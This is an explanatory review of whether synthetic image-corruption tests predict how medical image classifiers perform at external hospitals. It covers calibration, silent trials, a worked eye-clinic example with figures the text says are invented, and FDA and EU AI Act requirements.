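*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label, can reverse the relationship between clean accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy. Both are plausible in hospital data, where programs extract some labels from written reports and each scanner leaves its own traces in the images. Because the clean score is such a poor guide on Camelyon17, a corruption score could be more useful there than it was with photographs.

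The best evidence for corruption tests comes from street scenes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested models that outline objects such as cars and roads, using both corrupted images and ACDC, a set of real images taken in conditions such as snow, fog and darkness. A model's mean score over the corruptions correlated very strongly with its score on the real images. Among the individual corruptions, artificial snow predicted the real-image score well, but fog and brightness predicted it only weakly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) also reports a high correlation, but it draws on the same benchmark, so it is not independent confirmation.

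These street-scene correlations use raw scores, so they probably include the tendency of better models to do better on every test, which Taori and colleagues removed from their analysis. The real street images also differed from the training images mainly in weather and light, much as the corrupted ones did, whereas ImageNetV2 has no obvious artefact for a corruption to imitate. A corruption test is therefore more likely to predict results at a hospital with noisier or darker images than at one with different patients or a different definition of the disease.

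### Medical studies that measured both

It is still an open question whether medical classifiers that rank higher on programmed corruptions also rank higher at new hospitals. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two rankings for a large set of classifiers.

Several studies have tested the same models on both corrupted images and images from outside the training domain, but with too few models to show whether one score predicts the other. *MorphGen* (2025) tested its classifier of cancer in tissue images and several baselines under eight distortions and on out-of-domain tissue, and reports that its own model held up better under the distortions. *Stage-Aware Swin-Enhanced nnU-Net v2 for Robust Polyp Segmentation* compared two models on six corruptions and on 612 images from an external endoscopy collection. With only two models, the correlation between the scores is always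 exactly 1 or −1 unless the models tie on either score, so it is uninformative. With five networks, as many as in the original MedMNIST-C comparison, a correlation must be at least 0.88 to reach the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a correlation as weak as 0.24 with 80% probability would take about 134 models.

Results for single models are even harder to interpret. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* describes a model whose mean AUC on one dataset fell to 0.539, barely above guessing, after the researchers added sensor noise. They still cite other results as evidence that the model is robust to different cameras and sites. In *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease*, a model that uses photographs of the face and tongue had an AUC of 0.896 on an external test set. The AUC stayed between 0.893 and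 0.900 after mild changes in brightness, contrast and noise. The researchers take this as a sign that the model generalises across centres, but the score on the unaltered external images is better evidence, because brightening an image by 20% does not reproduce the differences between centres.

*HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind MedMNIST-C, tests a new training method directly on natural shifts, using skin images, Camelyon17 and retinal photographs from different datasets. The method improved AUC by 2.1% on average over existing methods. Measuring corruption scores for models already tested in this way would be an easy first step towards finding out how well those scores predict performance in deployment.

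### What a corruption test does well

A corruption test can show which kinds of image degradation affect a model most. In the retinopathy study, changes in brightness and contrast moved the mean AUC by at most 0.012, blur and strong JPEG compression lowered it by 0.03 to 0.07, and sensor noise lowered it the most. The developers had left noise out of the training images because it hides microaneurysms, the smallest lesions. A clinic that wants to use this model therefore has reason to check its camera's noise before its lighting.

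The test also shows how strong a fault must be before the model fails. The ResNet-18 that scored 89.6% on blood cells at severity 1 scored only 69.7% at severity 3. If a laboratory needs 85%, it can compare its own images with those two levels to judge how close the model is to falling below that threshold. Separate results for each severity can also reveal changes in rank that an average hides. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of models changed across seven levels of contrast in ImageNet-C. In *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (2026), two models that predict a person's sex from a brain scan swapped ranks under noise that neither was trained on. The researchers note that the noise changed the test images rather than the site or population.

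A corruption test needs no new patients or labels, so a developer can test 20 candidate models and take the best few to hospitals, where a specialist has to spend time labelling every image. Because the link with external performance is unproven, it's safer to use the test only to discard models that fail under mild forms of an image fault known to occur at the hospital. Small differences in average score are a poor reason to reject a model.

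### What it leaves out

MedMNIST-C applies one corruption at a time, but real faults often occur together. A photograph taken in a dim room may be both low in contrast and noisy. Suppose a lesion is 20 grey levels darker than its surroundings and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the contrast-to-noise ratio is 2. Halving the contrast before the noise arises lowers the ratio to 1, and so does doubling the noise. Doing both lowers it to 0.5. A model that passes each test separately could easily fail on the combination.

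The benchmark also doesn't measure how often each fault occurs in a particular clinic, and it omits some faults entirely. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* tested controlled pixel changes on wrist X-rays from one institution, and its limitations section lists motion blur, partly hidden anatomy and variation between views as untested.

The largest omission from corruption tests is new patients. In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored retinal models on ten datasets from several regions. On the only dataset taken with mobile phones, models pretrained on general images had a mean AUC 0.162 higher than models pretrained on eye images. A program could imitate the phone's optics, but the device may explain only part of the gap because, as Restrepo and colleagues point out, the patients and labels also differed.

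### Poor images in Thai clinics

Corruption tests also leave out the people who take the images and act on the results. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system returned a result much sooner than the eye specialists who had previously read the photographs. It did not grade photographs that it classified as too low in quality.

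In the first six months the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken, and without darkness a patient's pupils may stay too small for a good photograph. Under the study's rules, patients with ungradable images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. Slow internet also delayed screening.

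Refusing a poor image is safer than guessing, but only if someone then examines the patient. Suppose a system refuses 21% of images and detects 90% of the cases in the rest. If the disease is equally common in both groups and nobody follows up the refusals, the programme finds only 71% of cases. Beede and colleagues describe a later rule change, after which eye specialists reviewed ungradable images first and the patients were no longer all referred automatically.

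Running the whole system, including its quality check, on corrupted images and reporting the share of images refused at each severity could have given the testers some warning of this problem. That test could not have shown them that most clinics lacked a dark room or that a referral meant a long journey.

### Further tests, in order

Each test below is slower and more expensive than the one before it, so it makes sense to stop testing as soon as a model fails one.

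| Test | Failures it can catch |
|---|---|
| Local images at full resolution | Lost detail, unsuitable cropping, local faults and mixtures of faults |
| External sites | Reliance on habits or equipment of the training hospitals |
| Scanner and patient subgroups | Failures that a good average hides |
| Calibration and refusal | Misleading probabilities, too many or too few refusals |
| Silent trial | Wrong or missing inputs, an unexpected mix of patients, software faults |
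| Monitoring in use | Later changes in equipment, patients or staff behaviour |

A hospital should run the model on images from consecutive patients, including any rejected images that staff have kept, at the size and in the format the model will receive in use. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 138 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 1%, that means about 13,800 consecutive patients, so most hospitals will have to add known cases from their records. They can estimate sensitivity from the enriched sample, but they must use the true prevalence to calculate the positive predictive value. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) recommends scoring eye images by patient, because a person's two eyes are not independent.

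**External sites.** Everything adjustable, including the threshold, has to be fixed before a model is tested on data from external sites. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) followed this rule for its reported results, but it discloses that the team had scored two of the external collections during development and used what they learned, so it does not count those two as untouched. Data released after a model is built offers better protection. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) tested ten models on several cohorts, one of which became public only in February 2026, after all ten had been built.

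Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that large pretrained pathology models still have scanner bias, meaning their output for the same tissue depends on the machine that scanned it. Scanning the same slides on two machines tests the effect of a real change of equipment, and it provides matched pairs of images, which is also an advantage of corruption tests.

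Averages are especially risky here. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested whether 20 such models internally represent each tissue sample as closer to the same kind of tissue from another hospital or to a different kind from the same hospital. Even in the best model, about 9% of samples were closer to the different tissue from the same hospital, and in the worst model 99% were.

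Each subgroup also needs enough images to measure accuracy precisely. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained models to classify breast density on mammograms from one type of machine, then tested them on six other sets of 498 to 108,369 images. If a model is right 80% of the time, 498 independent images give a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The margin is wider for each density class because each has fewer images.

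**Calibration and refusal.** A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total number of predictions. If a model gives 100 patients a 90% probability of disease and 75 of them have it, the gap is 0.15. If it gives another 100 patients a 20% probability and 20 of them have it, the gap is 0. Each group makes up half the predictions, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.075.

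Developers often correct calibration by dividing the model's final scores by one fitted number, called the temperature. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) found that this failed to reduce the ECE in 49 of 288 tests of pathology models. A temperature fitted on the original data made calibration worse when the classifier transferred badly to new data, so the hospital should fit it on its own labelled images. ECE alone is also a poor basis for choosing a model. On one dataset with very few training labels, the model that ranked first on calibration had the lowest AUC and put 92% of the test images in a single class.

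The refusal rule needs its own test, in which the hospital can count how many images the system refuses, how many of these a clinician could read, and how many errors remain among the images it accepts. Restrepo and colleagues compared models on good and poor photographs, using the quality labels supplied with two of their datasets. For glaucoma, general-purpose language models had a perfect stability score across those groups but a mean AUC of only 0.630.

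In a **silent trial**, the model runs on live images, but clinicians don't see its answers. The hospital can discover, for example, that the software receives side views as well as frontal X-rays, or that some files arrive without the information it needs. Since nobody acts on the model's answers, this stage can't show how clinicians will respond to them, so observers need to be present when the model first goes live, as Beede and colleagues were in Thailand.

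True diagnoses may take months to arrive, so staff should also monitor figures that are available immediately, such as the shares of images refused and flagged. If they adapt the model, they should compare the new version with the old one on separate local images. Gu and colleagues found that the version that scored best on a dozen or so labelled images sometimes did worse than the original on images from unseen patients. Requiring evidence that a new version improved on the original reduced these harmful replacements by 30.8%.

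### From benchmark score to decision

Suppose an eye clinic wants software that flags OCT scans of patients who need a referral. The clinic starts with the OCTMNIST results of Mouton and colleagues, which favour adversarial training only if more than about 24% of images are corrupted. The clinic's figures are invented.

Staff inspect 500 recent scans and find visible faults in 30, or 6%. At that rate, the expected balanced accuracy is 79.6% for the standard network and 71.9% for the adversarially trained one, so the clinic has no reason to ask for adversarial training. It can't use the standard network either, because it accepts only images of 32 × 32 pixels. The benchmark has helped the clinic choose a training method, and the clinic now looks for a full-resolution model trained with targeted augmentation.

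Before testing this model, the clinic sets a minimum. On each of its two machines, the software must catch at least 90% of patients who need a referral, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 85%. A clinician will read every refused scan, so those patients count as caught.

| Machine | Patients needing referral | Flagged | Refused | Missed | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
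| Older | 200 | 188 | 4 | 8 | 96% | 92.3% to 98.0% |
| Newer | 100 | 76 | 14 | 10 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% |

The pooled figure of 94% would have passed. When the two machines are assessed separately, only the older one passes, and clinicians still read every scan from the newer one without the software.

In a one-month silent trial on the older machine, the model rejects 90 of 1,000 scans (9%), compared with 2% in the first test. Staff had deleted failed scans from the archive, so the first test included too few of them. The clinic has time to read only 50 extra scans a month, so it postpones the launch. It then trains operators to repeat a rejected scan while the patient is still there, and in the second month only 40 scans remain rejected.

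The false alarms were also manageable, so the software goes live on the older machine. With about 250 patients a week and a usual refusal rate of 4%, chance alone would rarely push the weekly rate above 7.7%, so a higher rate prompts a check of the machine.

### What the FDA and the EU AI Act ask

Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum corruption score. The FDA's main statement on testing is *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a list of ten principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in October 2021. They include using test data independent of the training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, paying attention to important patient subgroups, and monitoring after deployment. The principles are guidance rather than law. Koyun reasonably interprets them as a call for calibrated probabilities,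 though they do not mention calibration. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit for review, including subgroup results and monitoring plans.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup plans, and be protected, where appropriate, against adversarial examples. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this. Article 13 also requires the instructions to list any foreseeable circumstances that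 could affect accuracy. A table of scores by corruption and severity could supply part of that information.

These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires software to be reliable and to perform as intended.
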